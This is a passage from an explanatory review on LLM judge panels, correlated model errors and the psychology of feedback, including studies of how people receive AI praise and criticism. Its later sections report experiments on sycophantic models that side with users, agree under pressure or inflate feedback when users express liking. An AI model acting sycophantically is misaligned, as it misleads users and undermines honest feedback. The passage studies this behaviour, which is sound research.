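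People's errors overlapped less than the models' did. Kohli estimates that ten human labels are equivalent to between 4.0 and 5.8 independent votes on the three language datasets, although this estimate treats people as interchangeable.

### Comparing a panel with its best member

An earlier study is much more favourable to panels. Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues (2024), in *Replacing Judges with Juries*, combined three inexpensive models, GPT-3.5, Claude 3 Haiku and Command R, and compared them with GPT-4, the usual judge at the time. The table shows how well each agreed with people about whether answers to factual questions were correct, measured by kappa:

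| Judge | Natural Questions | TriviaQA | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.627 | 0.841 | 0.830 |
| Best member of the panel | 0.749 | 0.902 | 0.873 |
| Panel of three | 0.763 | 0.906 | 0.867 |

The panel beat GPT-4 on all three datasets and cost less than a seventh as much. Kohli explains the conflict by saying that Verga and colleagues compare the panel with the average judge, while *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* compares it with the best one. But Verga and colleagues mainly compare the panel with GPT-4, which was weaker at this task than most of the panel's members. That weakness came partly from the prompt, since telling GPT-4 not to overthink raised its kappa on Natural Questions to 0.725.

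The panel beat its best member by 0.014 and 0.004 on two datasets and trailed it by 0.006 on the third. The two studies therefore conflict less than they seem to. A panel can easily beat a judge chosen for its reputation, but it has little or no advantage over the best judge available.

However, finding the best judge requires checked answers, and the best panel member was Haiku on two datasets but Command R on the third. Without checked answers, a panel is a reasonable way to reduce the risk of relying on a poor judge. It also reduces biases that its members don't share, such as each model's preference for its own answers.

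### Stronger and larger panels

The judges in both studies are now old, and newer ones seem to share even more of their mistakes. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, compared several panels on 400 pairs of answers from RewardBench:

| Panel | Average accuracy of members | Error correlation | Effective votes | Accuracy of the majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five small open-weight models | 66% | 0.20 | 2.77 | 70.5% |
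| GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 92% | 0.56 | 1.41 | 93.3% |
| Six frontier and five open-weight models | 78% | 0.19 | 3.83 | 91.5% |

The three frontier models come from different companies, but together they amount to less than one and a half effective votes. Adding weaker models to a frontier panel raised the number of effective votes because the two groups tended to fail on different questions, but it did not produce the most accurate majority. A majority's accuracy also depends on how accurate the individual judges are, so a panel with 3.83 effective votes whose judges average 78% can be less accurate than one with 1.41 whose judges average 92%.

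Voting can even reduce accuracy. On 300 pairs from a safety dataset, the same three frontier models were right 71% of the time on average, but their majority vote was right only 68% of the time. With three judges, this happens when the cases where only one judge is right outnumber the cases where only one is wrong.

Shared mistakes can also distort statistical tests. If ten judges each compare the same 100 pairs of answers, their votes on each pair are related, so a test that treats all 1,000 votes as independent can overstate the evidence. In up to 28% of their samples, Hossain and colleagues found a statistically significant difference when they counted every vote separately but not when they counted each pair once. Their main panel for this test had ten judges, made by giving five small models two prompts each, and provided about as much information as 3.5 independent judges.

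The average correlation between judges can miss a subgroup that fails together. When Hossain and colleagues simulated such a subgroup, with shared failures on up to 20% of the questions, the apparent number of effective votes rose from 3.4 to 6.0 even as the majority became less reliable. Anyone relying on a panel should therefore also check which judges fail together and on which questions.

Adding more judges has little effect. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (Li, Yu and Li, 2026) found that 32 models provided only 2.0 to 2.2 effective votes on the three language datasets. It also measured how well a panel reproduces the division of opinion among 100 people, which matters when a question has no single right answer. By that measure, the 32 models did about as well as two to four people chosen at random.

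The choice of models for a panel matters more than their number. Li and colleagues started with the five or seven most accurate models and replaced one or two with models ranked between 15th and 32nd. The best replacements raised the accuracy of the majority vote by 0.1 to 1.1 points and made the panel's errors more varied. The researchers chose the replacements and measured the gain on the same questions, so the gain on new questions could be smaller.

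### When AI reviewers repeat one another

Written criticism leaves more room for variety than a choice between two or three labels, but models repeat one another here too. In their study of papers from *Nature* and its sister journals, Kim and colleagues paired every criticism by one reviewer with every criticism by another. They estimate that both criticisms made the same point in about 21% of pairs from two models, 3% from two people, and 5% from a person and a model.

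These percentages exaggerate the contrast because the models could make at most five criticisms per paper. Two shared points are 2 of 16 possible pairs (12.5%) when each reviewer makes four criticisms, but 2 of 81 (2.5%) when each makes nine. The models averaged 4.2 criticisms and the people 8.8. At those lengths, the reported rates amount to three or four matches between two AI reviews and two or three between two human ones. So the models seem to have repeated most of one another's short lists, while people repeated less than a third of one another's longer ones. The limit may also have increased the repetition by leading every model to report the most obvious problems.

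A single AI reviewer can still add variety to a human panel. One model made about 27% of the criticisms that a given human reviewer had made, close to the 26% or so that another human made. Replacing all the human reviewers with models would lose many more human criticisms. Three models together criticised 83% of the parts of a paper that people had criticised, but made only 46% of the same criticisms.

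An author who gets the same objection from three models should therefore not treat it as three objections.

### Correcting for what judges share

In *CARE*, Zhao, Shin and colleagues (2026) try to remove shared errors instead of only measuring them. Their method looks for confounders, which are influences other than quality that move several judges' scores together. Length is a typical example. If many judges prefer long answers, the agreement between their scores will reflect length as well as quality.

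The method uses the scores that many judges gave to many pieces of work, without requiring a correct answer, to estimate which judges' scores move together. It then separates direct links between particular judges from a few hidden factors that affect many judges. The version for numerical scores treats the strongest of these factors as quality and the others as confounders. Finally, it weights each judge's scores by how closely they follow the quality factor.

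Zhao and colleagues tested CARE with 11 to 20 small models as judges. On all six datasets with numerical scores, its average error was smaller than that of a majority vote, by as much as 26.8%. But majority voting is a crude way to combine scores, and on the dataset with the 26.8% reduction, CARE's error was only 9% smaller than that of a simple average. The researchers report an overall reduction of 12.75% compared with majority voting, but they pooled errors from different scales, so the dataset with the largest errors dominates that figure. The average of the six percentage reductions is about 18% compared with majority voting and 15% compared with simple averaging.

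CARE also reduced the effect of superficial changes. Adding a fake citation to an answer changed the judges' average score by about 0.33 points on a scale from 1 to 10, and CARE's score by 0.23. On six datasets that called for a choice between two options, one of CARE's two versions was the most accurate method on five. But the version for numerical scores did worse than a plain majority vote on three of them.

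CARE's main weakness is that it assumes the strongest factor the judges share is quality. If every judge prefers long answers strongly enough, CARE will treat length as quality. The version for numerical scores also can't detect a constant bias, because adding a point to every score leaves the correlations between judges unchanged. Zhao and colleagues suggest using a small set of human ratings to identify the quality factor when the assumption is doubtful. CARE may suit a pipeline that scores thousands of reports, but a writer with a single report has too little data to use it.

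### When a second model helps

A second model can find flaws that the first one missed, even if its agreement with the first is weak evidence. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, tested this on 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts in Korean. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote them all, and each contained five planted errors. Claude then reviewed them in a new conversation, as did GPT-5.4 and two Gemini models.

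One review by Claude and one by GPT-5.4 together found 85 of the 150 errors (56.7%), compared with 64 (42.7%) for two reviews by Claude. In the mixed pair, Claude found 56 errors and GPT-5.4 found 64, and 35 of these were the same. If the two reviews had been independent, they would have shared about 24 errors and found about 96 in total. The models therefore overlapped more than chance would predict, but each still found errors the other missed.

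Some of the benefit may come from GPT-5.4 being a better reviewer rather than from using two different models. On the 29 pieces where every review succeeded, two reviews by GPT-5.4 found 52% of the errors and the mixed pair found 57%, which was not a statistically significant difference. The counting method may also have favoured GPT-5.4, because the program that matched findings to errors relied partly on Korean keywords, and two-thirds of Claude's reviews in the main comparison were in English.

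A weaker second model is a less promising choice. On average, a review by Gemini 2.5 Flash found 20% of the errors, and one by Claude found 27%. The type of work also made a difference. On a measure that combines finding errors with avoiding false reports, Claude scored slightly higher than GPT-5.4 on code (40.7 against 37.2), but GPT-5.4 scored much higher on the tutorials (42.1 against 24.5).

Every additional reviewer also adds false objections. Song attributes 187 of the 1,995 false findings by GPT-5.4 and the Gemini models (9.4%) to gaps or biases in the reviewer's knowledge. In most of the 187, the reviewer objected that a tool or feature didn't exist, perhaps because the reviewer had not seen it in training. The count is rough because a keyword search sorted the findings and nobody checked the results.

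The severity labels on these models' findings were of little help in deciding which to check first. The models called 70.0% of their true findings "Major" or "Critical", but also 54.7% of their false ones, a likelihood ratio of only 1.28. If 30% of a reviewer's findings are true, a severe label raises the chance that a finding is true to about 35%. The labels may be somewhat more informative than this, because Song counted every finding that didn't match a planted error as false, even if it identified a real flaw that was already there.

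### Evidence that doesn't share the models' errors

*Refute-or-Promote* (Agarwal, 2026) describes an extreme case of misleading agreement. During a search for security flaws in widely used software, more than 80 AI agents, including all ten assigned to review the finding, endorsed a flaw that did not exist. They had all relied on the same mistaken assumption, and one empirical test of the software refuted the finding.

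Agents in the same project also unanimously dismissed a flaw that turned out to be real. Agreement is still evidence, but much weaker evidence than you would expect from the number of votes. Kohli's judges were right 91% of the time on MNLI when they were unanimous and 63% of the time when they weren't, so Agarwal goes too far in concluding that unanimity by itself should not increase anyone's confidence.

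A check provides stronger evidence if it would go wrong for different reasons than the judges. Kohli's nine judges were worth 2.18 independent votes on MNLI, and a tenth judge whose errors were equally correlated with theirs would raise this only to 2.21. An equally accurate source with independent errors would raise it to 3.18, if its answer got almost half as much weight as the whole panel's.

A test is often the best source of this kind because its result depends on the work itself, not on what models have learned to expect. Dividing 300 by 1,200 shows whether the library proposal's "30% rise" is right, regardless of how many models dispute it. But the test must measure the right thing. Agarwal reports one test that seemed to confirm a flaw but had detected its own calculation rather than the software's behaviour. A model that misunderstands a problem can easily write a test that contains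 the same mistake.

Outside sources can also be independent of the models. If five models produce the claim that Sunday opening brought no new readers to other towns, the claim may come from one article. Visitor figures from one of those towns would be better evidence than a sixth model's agreement. Two reports that cite the article would add almost nothing.

People are most useful when they know something that neither the work nor the models' training contains. A librarian might remember that a school reading competition took place in July, which would give the proposal's author a new reason to doubt the trial. The author should ask for the librarian's opinion before sharing the models' critiques, because the librarian may otherwise repeat them.

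## What feedback does to the person who receives it

Even a true criticism may not improve the next draft, because improvement also depends on how the writer responds. For much of the twentieth century, most psychologists assumed that feedback interventions, which tell people how well they performed a task, nearly always helped. Kluger and DeNisi, in *Feedback Interventions* (1998), trace this belief partly to an influential 1956 review by Ammons, which passed over contrary results. In one, a device that immediately showed students whether their multiple-choice answers were correct improved learning in most cases but reduced it in some, such as Russian vocabulary. Ammons also treated people's liking for feedback as evidence that it improves their performance.

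### How often feedback helps

*The effects of feedback interventions on performance* (Kluger and DeNisi, 1996) combined 607 comparisons between people who received feedback and people who did not. The comparisons came from 131 usable papers, out of about 3,000 screened, and were based on 23,663 observations. On average, the groups with feedback performed 0.41 standard deviations better (*d* = 0.41), so a typical person who received feedback did better than about 66% of those who didn't. But in over 38% of the comparisons, the group with feedback did worse.

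Even if feedback always helped, some results would be negative by chance, because small studies give imprecise results. Kluger and DeNisi found that the 607 effects had a variance of 0.97, whereas sampling error alone would produce a variance of 0.09. If the true effect were 0.41 in every study, the results would have a standard deviation of √0.09, or 0.3, and on a bell curve only about 9% of them would be negative. Subtracting 0.09 from 0.97 leaves a variance of 0.88 for real differences between the effects, which is a standard deviation of about 0.94. With that much variation around a mean of 0.41, about a third of the true effects would be negative.

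The average is therefore a poor guide to what any particular piece of feedback will do. The 38% counts comparisons between groups, so it doesn't mean that feedback harmed 38% of the people, and some of the negative results must be due to chance. The comparisons were also not independent, since each paper supplied between four and five on average. The 38% also isn't the probability that a critique will harm a writer today, because the 131 papers are not a random sample of the feedback people receive.

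### Feedback intervention theory

Kluger and DeNisi proposed a theory to explain why the effects vary so much. It starts from the idea that people compare feedback with a standard, such as a goal, and act on the gap between the two. The person who wrote the library proposal wants a convincing case for Sunday opening. A critic's remark that the July figures prove little reveals a gap between that aim and the draft.

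People have many standards at once, and the theory arranges them in a hierarchy of three broad levels. The lowest covers the details of how to do the task, such as which months to compare. The middle covers doing the task well, which here means producing a convincing proposal. The highest covers goals beyond the task, including goals about the self, such as being competent or keeping a manager's respect.

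Attention is limited, so a gap affects behaviour only if the person attends to it. People normally attend to the middle level, the task itself, but feedback can move their attention down to a detail ("Compare July with the previous July") or up to what kind of person they are ("This is an embarrassingly careless proposal"). The theory's central prediction is that feedback becomes less effective as attention moves away from the task and towards the self.

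Someone who notices a gap can respond in four ways:

- change their behaviour, as when the author finds figures for the previous July;
- change the standard, by deciding that the proposal only needs to start a discussion;
- abandon the standard, by giving up on the proposal;
- reject the feedback, by deciding that the critic is wrong.

People are more likely to increase their effort when the goal is clear, they are committed to it and they expect to succeed. The other three responses also close the gap, but they leave the draft unchanged. Sometimes that is right. The critic who said the proposal omitted staff costs was wrong, so the author should reject that claim. The theory describes what moves people towards one response or another, but it does not include whether the feedback is true.

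### Why attention to the self can harm performance

Kluger and DeNisi give two reasons why feedback that draws attention to the self might make performance worse. Thinking about oneself takes mental resources away from the task, and it produces emotions that can get in the way. An author wondering whether colleagues think them careless has less attention for seasonal patterns in library visits.

The harm should be greatest on difficult tasks, and revising a report is closer to difficult than to simple. On simple or familiar tasks, attention to the self may even help. Kluger and DeNisi describe an experiment by Kairi in which people had to pick the odd one out of three lights, with or without the experimenter sitting beside them. The experimenter's presence made people move their hand to the light faster. It also seemed to make them slower to choose a light, though that difference was not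 statistically significant. In the 1996 data, feedback likewise helped more when the task was simple or familiar, so the people who most needed feedback tended to gain least from it.

Whether the feedback was positive or negative made no difference to performance on average. Kluger and DeNisi suggest that this is because people respond to feedback in two ways. How pleasant they find it depends on its direction, and the further they exceed the standard, the more their thoughts drift from the task. How aroused they are and how much they think about the task depend on the size of the gap between their performance and the standard, in either direction. These responses may affect performance differently, so whether feedback is positive or negative predicts little by itself.

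Positive feedback in this sense reports a success, as in "the cost estimate is correct." Praise such as "you have a real gift for this" directs attention to the writer, so the theory puts it in the same class as an insult.

### Which kinds of feedback did better

Kluger and DeNisi tested the theory by comparing the average effect of feedback with and without particular features:

| Feature of the feedback | Mean *d* with the feature | Mean *d* without it |
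|---|---|---|
| Praise | 0.09 | 0.34 |
| Discouragement | −0.14 | 0.33 |
| The correct solution | 0.43 | 0.25 |
| Progress since earlier attempts | 0.55 | 0.28 |
| Delivery by computer | 0.41 | 0.23 |

Feedback containing praise had almost no effect, and discouraging feedback made performance slightly worse. Both results fit the theory, because praise and discouragement can draw attention to the self. Giving the correct solution or information about progress keeps attention on the task. The theory also fits the advantage of feedback from a computer, if a mark on a screen makes people think less about how they look to someone else.

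A weakness of these comparisons is that they are between studies. Nobody assigned praise at random across the collection, so the studies that included it may have differed in other ways, such as the difficulty of the task. The correct solution also supplies information that people can use wherever their attention is, so its advantage is weak evidence for a theory about attention. Kluger and DeNisi called the theory preliminary and said that the role of the task was still poorly understood.

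The computer result needs careful interpretation because computers have changed. A program in 1996 could report a mark or a correct answer without adding a personal remark, whereas a chatbot may open with "What a thoughtful proposal!"

### Later evidence from education

The largest later analysis supports the view that useful information makes feedback effective. In *The Power of Feedback Revisited*, Wisniewski, Zierer and Hattie (2020) combined 994 effects from 435 studies of students and teachers. The average effect was 0.55, or 0.48 after they removed 35 extreme values. Some of those values were not credible, such as 11.98 in a study that used music as a reward.

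In Wisniewski and colleagues' analysis, 17% of the effects were negative, less than half the share that Kluger and DeNisi found. The lower share doesn't show that feedback has become safer. About a quarter of the effects came from studies that compared the same people before and after feedback. People often improve with practice anyway, so these studies should produce fewer negative results. Their average effect was 0.63, compared with 0.42 in studies with a control group. Journals may also have published too few disappointing results. Small studies in journals reported suspiciously large effects, but those in dissertations didn't. The average effect was 0.49 in journals and 0.36 in dissertations. The two analyses also overlap, because Wisniewski and colleagues reused the educational part of Kluger and DeNisi's data.

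The effect of feedback depended strongly on its content. Students who got "high-information" feedback learned whether they were right, saw the correct answer and got help monitoring how they were working. A more recent analysis by Cai and colleagues (2023) covers learning with technology. Clearing House Unterricht's *Lernen in technologiegestützten Lernumgebungen* (2026), a German summary for teachers, gives the analysis's results by type of feedback, expressed as *g*, which is *d* corrected for small samples.

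| Content of the feedback | Average effect | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Reward or punishment | 0.24 | Wisniewski and colleagues |
| Right or wrong, or the correct answer | 0.46 | Wisniewski and colleagues |
| High-information | 0.99 | Wisniewski and colleagues |
| Right or wrong only | 0.23 | Clearing House Unterricht |
| The correct solution | 0.36 | Clearing House Unterricht |
| An explanation | 0.69 | Clearing House Unterricht |
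| Advice on planning and monitoring one's work | 0.52 | Clearing House Unterricht |

In both analyses, feedback that only gave a judgment had a smaller effect than feedback that explained. The figures from Cai and colleagues' analysis rest on only 7 to 14 studies each, and the 0.99 for high-information feedback rests on 42 effects, so the ranking is more reliable than the exact effect sizes. All of these results fit feedback intervention theory, but they also fit the simpler idea that people do better when they know what to do. Telling these explanations apart would require experiments that keep the information the same and vary only the remarks about the person.

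Rewards and punishments can also reduce motivation, which fits the theory's prediction about feedback that doesn't concern the task. Wisniewski and colleagues found that feedback improved motivation less than it improved knowledge (effect sizes of 0.33 and 0.51). Of the effects on motivation, 21% were negative, and rewards or punishments accounted for 86% of those.

The evidence on praise has become less one-sided since 1996. *The Future of Feedback* (Meyer, Köller and colleagues, 2026) reports on a meeting of 50 researchers who reviewed the field. Praise can strengthen motivation when it refers to something the learner controls, such as effort or strategy, or when it signals progress. It can also reduce engagement if it implies that the goal has already been reached. This fits Kluger and DeNisi's account, because a person who sees no gap has no reason to keep working. One study presented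 at the meeting found that negative feedback lowered students' confidence in their abilities and made them feel threatened, and that they didn't use it. Many students don't engage with feedback of any kind. Some participants warned against treating the meta-analyses as settled, because many of the underlying studies may be too small.

### Feedback to doctors

Most of this evidence comes from education, but health care offers a more realistic test with working professionals. In "audit and feedback", someone measures how often a doctor follows good practice, for example in prescribing, and then shows the doctor the result. *Audit and feedback* (2026), the latest version of a review by Cochrane, which specialises in summarising medical evidence, covers 292 randomised trials.

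Feedback had a small typical effect, raising the share of cases in which professionals did the right thing by a median of 2.7 percentage points across 558 outcomes. The middle half of the results ran from 0.0 to 8.6 points, so about a quarter of the outcomes showed no improvement or a decline. The weighted average was higher, at 6.2 points. An earlier edition, with fewer trials (140), had found a higher median of 4.3 points, according to *No more ‘business as usual’ with audit and feedback interventions*.

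Several features associated with larger gains fit the theory. Feedback worked better when it included a specific plan for improvement, which directs attention to the task, and when it compared performance with a benchmark, which supplies a clear standard. Doctors with more room for improvement also gained more.

Other results fit the theory less well. Comparing doctors with their best-performing peers was associated with larger gains, although Kluger and DeNisi link comparisons with other people to worries about one's own standing. Involving a respected colleague who already knew the recipient also helped, although the theory's account of computer delivery suggests that a personal relationship should make feedback less effective. Repeated feedback was associated with smaller gains.

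These results might still be consistent with the theory. A top performer's record can embarrass people, but it also shows what is achievable and so can serve as a standard, and comparison with the average of all peers had no significant effect. Prescribing is also a familiar task, so attention to the self may do little harm or even help. But these explanations were proposed after the results were known. Most of the evidence about particular features also comes from comparisons between trials, and in over half of the trial groups the professionals received training as well as feedback, so the effects may not be due to feedback alone.

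### Feedback from computers and AI

Later studies give only mixed support for the advantage Kluger and DeNisi found for computer feedback. Wisniewski and colleagues found no significant difference between spoken feedback, written feedback, and feedback by video, audio or computer. Their last category combines recorded teachers with computers, so this result doesn't directly contradict the earlier one.

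*Automated feedback and writing* combines 84 effects from 20 studies with 2,828 participants and finds an average improvement in writing of 0.55. This estimate adjusts for how well people wrote beforehand. Without that adjustment it rises to 0.77, which may help explain why another analysis reported 0.86.

Whether AI feedback is better than human feedback remains unclear. Kaliisa, Misiejuk and colleagues (2025), in *How does artificial intelligence compare to human feedback?*, analysed 41 studies with 4,813 students. AI had an average advantage of 0.25, but the 95% confidence interval ran from −0.11 to 0.60, so the true average could be a small advantage for people or a substantial one for AI. That interval includes both zero and the gap of 0.18 between computers and other sources in Kluger and DeNisi's table.

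Averages of this kind may also be too high. *Effect of Artificial Intelligence on Learning* pools 1,840 effects from 67 meta-analyses of AI in education and finds severe publication bias and extreme differences between studies. It covers many uses of AI besides feedback, but its findings are a reason to distrust any single impressive figure.

### Better performance is not the same as better judgment

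These meta-analyses measure how well people perform after receiving feedback, not whether they can tell valid feedback from invalid feedback. Very different responses to feedback can result in the same performance.

The harsh critique of the 100-passage report contained 19 correct objections and 38 false ones. Suppose that repairing a flaw raises the report's quality by one point and rewriting a sound passage lowers it by half a point. A writer who acts on every objection gains 19 points and loses 19, which leaves the report no better than if the writer had ignored the critique. A study that measured only the final report's quality would therefore find that feedback had no effect in either case. To gain the full 19 points, a writer would have to act on only the correct objections. A study could identify such writers only by recording which objections each writer accepted.

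The moderator table doesn't show what people believe about feedback either. Praise has an average effect of 0.09, but some of that praise may have been deserved. Explanations make correct feedback more useful, but they could also make false objections more persuasive. Experiments on how people weigh praise and criticism from AI give more direct evidence of what they believe.

### Preparing a critique for its reader

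The most direct application of feedback intervention theory is to remove remarks about the author, both insults and compliments such as "you clearly have a talent for this", before the author reads the critique. Neutral rewriting already removes such remarks, and the theory is a reason to do it first. Authors who edit out the insults themselves have already read them, so it is better to have a colleague or a model do it.

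Kluger and DeNisi's one clear piece of advice to people who give feedback is to combine it with goals set in advance. A writer can do this alone by writing down what the work has to achieve before reading the critique. The library author might write, "The council should be able to see whether Sunday opening caused the extra visits." Given that goal, the July comparison matters a great deal and the complaint about lifeless prose hardly at all. A written goal also makes it harder to lower the standard without noticing.

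Asking the evaluator for the correction and the reason behind each objection also helps. For the percentage, that means "300/1,200 is 25%, not 30%". An answer like this is more useful than a verdict alone and easier to check.

Feedback about progress was effective in Kluger and DeNisi's table, but an evaluator's score is a poor measure of progress. In the experiment with repeated cosmetic edits to papers, most of the apparent improvement in scores came from run-to-run variation. A list of confirmed faults, with the repaired ones crossed off, shows progress without depending on the evaluator's next score.

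The theory also gives writers reason to distrust their urge to dismiss a critique, because rejecting feedback closes an uncomfortable gap immediately, whether or not the feedback is true. A simple safeguard is to write down, for each rejected claim, a reason that refers to the work, such as "staff costs are on page two". "The critic is hostile" would not qualify, since a hostile critic may still be right.

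## How people weigh praise and criticism from AI

A person who receives a critique can like it, believe it or act on it well, and none of these guarantees the others. Liking a critique means finding it pleasant, respectful or satisfying. People show that they believe it by rating it as valid or changing their opinion. Acting on it well means making the changes the work needs and leaving the rest alone. The library proposal's author might resent the remark about July and January but still accept it and fix the comparison. Researchers can measure liking with a single question, but to measure whether someone acted well, they need to know what was wrong with the work.

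### Judging a product and judging oneself

In *First Impressions*, Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) asked 278 people to consider buying a friend four products, including a camera and a dog leash. Participants rated each product after reading the seller's description, again after reading either an AI summary of customer reviews or four of the reviews, and a third time after reading whichever of these they had not yet seen. A product's positive and negative summaries covered the same features and differed only in their judgments, such as whether the autofocus was "fast" or "slow".

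The table, worked out from the researchers' regression, shows how far an AI summary moved people's attitude in its own direction on a five-point scale:

| Position of the AI summary | Positive summary | Negative summary |
|---|---|---|
| Before the reviews | 0.30 | 1.48 |
| After the reviews | 0.16 | 0.62 |

Negative summaries moved opinions more than positive ones whether people read them first or later, but their effect was more than twice as large when people read them first. The customers' own reviews had about the same influence in either position.

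Some of the gap between the effects of positive and negative summaries may come from the scale. A person who starts at 4 out of 5 can fall three points but rise only one, and a seller's description probably leaves most people with a favourable view. The regression adjusts for the earlier rating but can't remove this problem, because it assumes that the rating matters in the same way for both kinds of summary. People who had already read reviews, half of which were negative, presumably started nearer the middle. Negative summaries still had more effect on them, so the asymmetry is probably real but smaller than the top row suggests.

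Participants also often misjudged what had influenced them. In about 28% of cases, they ranked the reviews as more helpful even though the AI summary had influenced them more. They made the opposite mistake in only about 5% of cases.

An earlier experiment seems to support the opposite conclusion. In *The Power of Perception in Human-AI Interaction*, Lee (2024) had 238 people play a simulated investment game and then gave them predictions about their future investing, supposedly from an AI, astrology and a personality test. Lee had written the predictions in advance and assigned them at random. Lee told half the participants that they would invest rationally and earn more, and the other half that they would invest impulsively and earn less. On a seven-point scale, people rated the positive predictions as more valid than the negative ones (4.89 against 3.70) and more personal (5.18 against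 3.70). The gap in validity is about three-quarters of a standard deviation. People also rated the positive predictions as more reliable and more useful, by about 0.7 points each.

The two experiments measured different things, so together they don't establish that people believe criticism of products and praise of themselves. Wang and colleagues measured changes of opinion, while Lee asked how valid a prediction seemed. Someone could call a negative prediction invalid and still become less confident about investing. People's prior knowledge also differed. A shopper has little reason to doubt a bad report about an unfamiliar dog leash, but knows a good deal about their own habits. The positive predictions may also have matched how some participants had just played, and Lee's analysis doesn't account for their results in the game.

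The preference for good news in Lee's experiment was about as strong for astrology and the personality test as for AI, so it isn't specific to AI. To test whether the target explains the difference, researchers would have to ask both questions about both targets, starting from similar opinions. The answer matters for feedback on written work because a draft is a product that also reflects on its author. A manager might give too much weight to an AI's criticism of a colleague's report, while the colleague might give it too little.

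### Encouragement alongside criticism

*Understanding and Supporting Peer Review Using AI-reframed Positive Summary* (Yang, Uhde and colleagues, 2025) tested the effects of adding a positive summary or a high score to a harsh critique. The researchers asked 137 people to write a cover letter for a job in social media and, a few days later, to revise it in response to feedback. Everyone received a harsh critique of their own letter, written by GPT-4. About half also received a 50-word summary that presented the same criticisms as opportunities. Separately, the researchers told some participants that their letter had scored 4 out of 5 and others that it had scored 2, regardless of its quality. Participants learned only at the end that a model had written the feedback.

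The positive summary led people to rate both the critique (6.17 against 5.45) and its author (5.80 against 5.15) as fairer on seven-point scales. The summary did not change how useful they found the critique or how expert they thought its author was.

People who received the summary also rated their own effort and revised letters more highly than those who didn't (5.62 against 5.15). Two independent raters who didn't know the study's purpose saw no such improvement. Their scores averaged about 13.3 with the summary and 13.1 without it, on a scale from 4 to 20. With this many participants, the margin of error is about one point, so a modest benefit or harm remains possible.

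The random score had the opposite pattern. A low score made people feel worse and revise more, although it contained no information about their letter. The extra revision did not produce a detectable improvement either.

The writers' explanations suggest that many of them chose which criticisms to act on for reasons other than whether they were correct. One ignored "the rudest parts", another chose the suggestions that were easiest to insert, and a third acted only on specific ones. Favoring specific criticisms is sensible because they are easier to check, but rudeness and convenience are weak evidence of whether a criticism is right.

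Sakib, Rayasam and Dey (2026), in *Expecting Too Much, Getting Too Little*, compared encouragement, evaluation and a combination of the two in a mock job interview with an AI. Each version went to 30 people, who rated it on a five-point scale:

| Feedback | Useful | Made me feel acknowledged | Increased my confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encouragement | 3.47 | 3.10 | 3.30 |
| Evaluation | 2.97 | 2.70 | 2.93 |
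| Both | 3.53 | 3.40 | 2.67 |

Participants rated evaluation alone least useful, even though it contained suggestions for better answers and the encouragement deliberately contained none. Adding encouragement raised that rating by more than half a point, which suggests that people judge usefulness partly by how the feedback makes them feel.

The combination of encouragement and criticism had the lowest average confidence rating, though the difference from encouragement alone narrowly missed statistical significance. Confidence ratings also varied more for the combination (standard deviation 1.35) than for encouragement alone (0.54). Some participants may have taken the criticism as honest help and others as a sign that the praise was insincere. Participants could not revise their answers after the feedback, so the experiment measured how they received the advice but not whether it helped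 them.

### Feedback that takes the user's side

A sycophantic model may leave out the criticism that mixed feedback would contain. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, studied how such models affect people's judgment of personal conflicts. In one experiment, 804 people imagined they had written a post on a Reddit forum where readers decide who is at fault. Readers had blamed the writer in every case. Participants then saw an AI response that sided with either the writer or the readers. In a second experiment, 800 people discussed a real conflict of their own with a model over eight rounds.

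The table shows how much higher or lower people's ratings were after the response that took their side, on a seven-point scale:

| Rating | Imagined conflict | Own conflict |
|---|---|---|
| "I was in the right" | +2.04 | +1.04 |
| Willingness to apologise or make amends | −1.45 | −0.49 |
| Quality of the response | +0.64 | +0.46 |
| Likelihood of using the model again | +0.83 | +0.61 |

The first row concerns belief, and the last two are closer to liking. Trust in the model's competence also rose by slightly under half a point in both experiments. In the first experiment, the researchers also varied tone, making some responses sound like a close friend and others like a machine. The friendlier tone affected how moral people thought the model was, but only agreement changed whether they thought they were in the right in the conflict.

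For people's own conflicts, Cheng and colleagues instructed one model to treat the user's actions as justified and the other to treat them as unjustified. Neither model was neutral, so the difference of 1.04 combines the effect of flattery with the effect of blame. The researchers also chose ambiguous kinds of conflict, so some of the people the first model supported may have been in the right.

In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) included a model with no special instructions and also looked at what people produced. They gave GPT-5.4-mini one of four sets of instructions. In one study, 200 people discussed policy questions, such as a four-day working week, with the model. In another, 198 people wrote two emails, asked the model for feedback and revised them. The first column of results below comes from a separate test in which a simulated user kept arguing for a wrong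 answer.

| Instructions to the model | Accuracy under pressure | Discussions that changed an opinion | Discussions that lowered confidence | Gain in writing score (0–5 scale) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Be objective | 81.9% | 36.1% | 13.9% | 0.337 |
| None | 59.6% | 37.7% | 3.6% | 0.285 |
| Be supportive | 44.7% | 35.7% | 7.0% | 0.316 |
| Agree with the user | 8.7% | 38.9% | 9.7% | 0.239 |

The objective model was the most accurate and the least liked. On five-point scales, people rated it 0.78 points lower for respect, 0.64 lower for satisfaction and 0.52 lower for trust than the ordinary model, which had no instructions. Naveed and Fain had instructed the objective model to be respectful, but they did not vary tone and agreement separately, so people may have disliked its manner, its disagreement or both. Making the ordinary model more sycophantic did not raise its ratings, perhaps because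 it was already so agreeable. When users said they really liked a piece of work, the ordinary model's feedback became more positive in 94.7% of comparisons, and even the objective model's did in 65.2%.

The researchers could infer little about the writing from people's approval of a model. People who worked with the objective model added about 15 words to an email, compared with 7 for the supportive model, but an automated grader found no significant difference in final quality. The estimated advantage of the objective model over the one without instructions was 0.03 points, with a 95% interval from −0.13 to 0.18. The study can't exclude an advantage of 0.18 points, which would matter because the average gain was only about 0.3. The emails were short and fairly easy, which left little room for good criticism to improve them. The ratings of respect and trust came from the policy discussions,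 so no one has shown that the people writing emails disliked the objective feedback.

Naveed and Fain found that the share of discussions that changed an opinion was almost the same for all four models, which seems to conflict with Cheng and colleagues' large effects. But this share included changes in either direction. When Naveed and Fain took direction into account, people who talked to the objective model had moved further towards disagreeing with the policy than those who talked to the ordinary one. The two teams also made different comparisons, with Cheng and colleagues comparing support with blame on a personal matter, and Naveed and Fain comparing degrees of agreeableness on public policy.

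### Human and AI feedback

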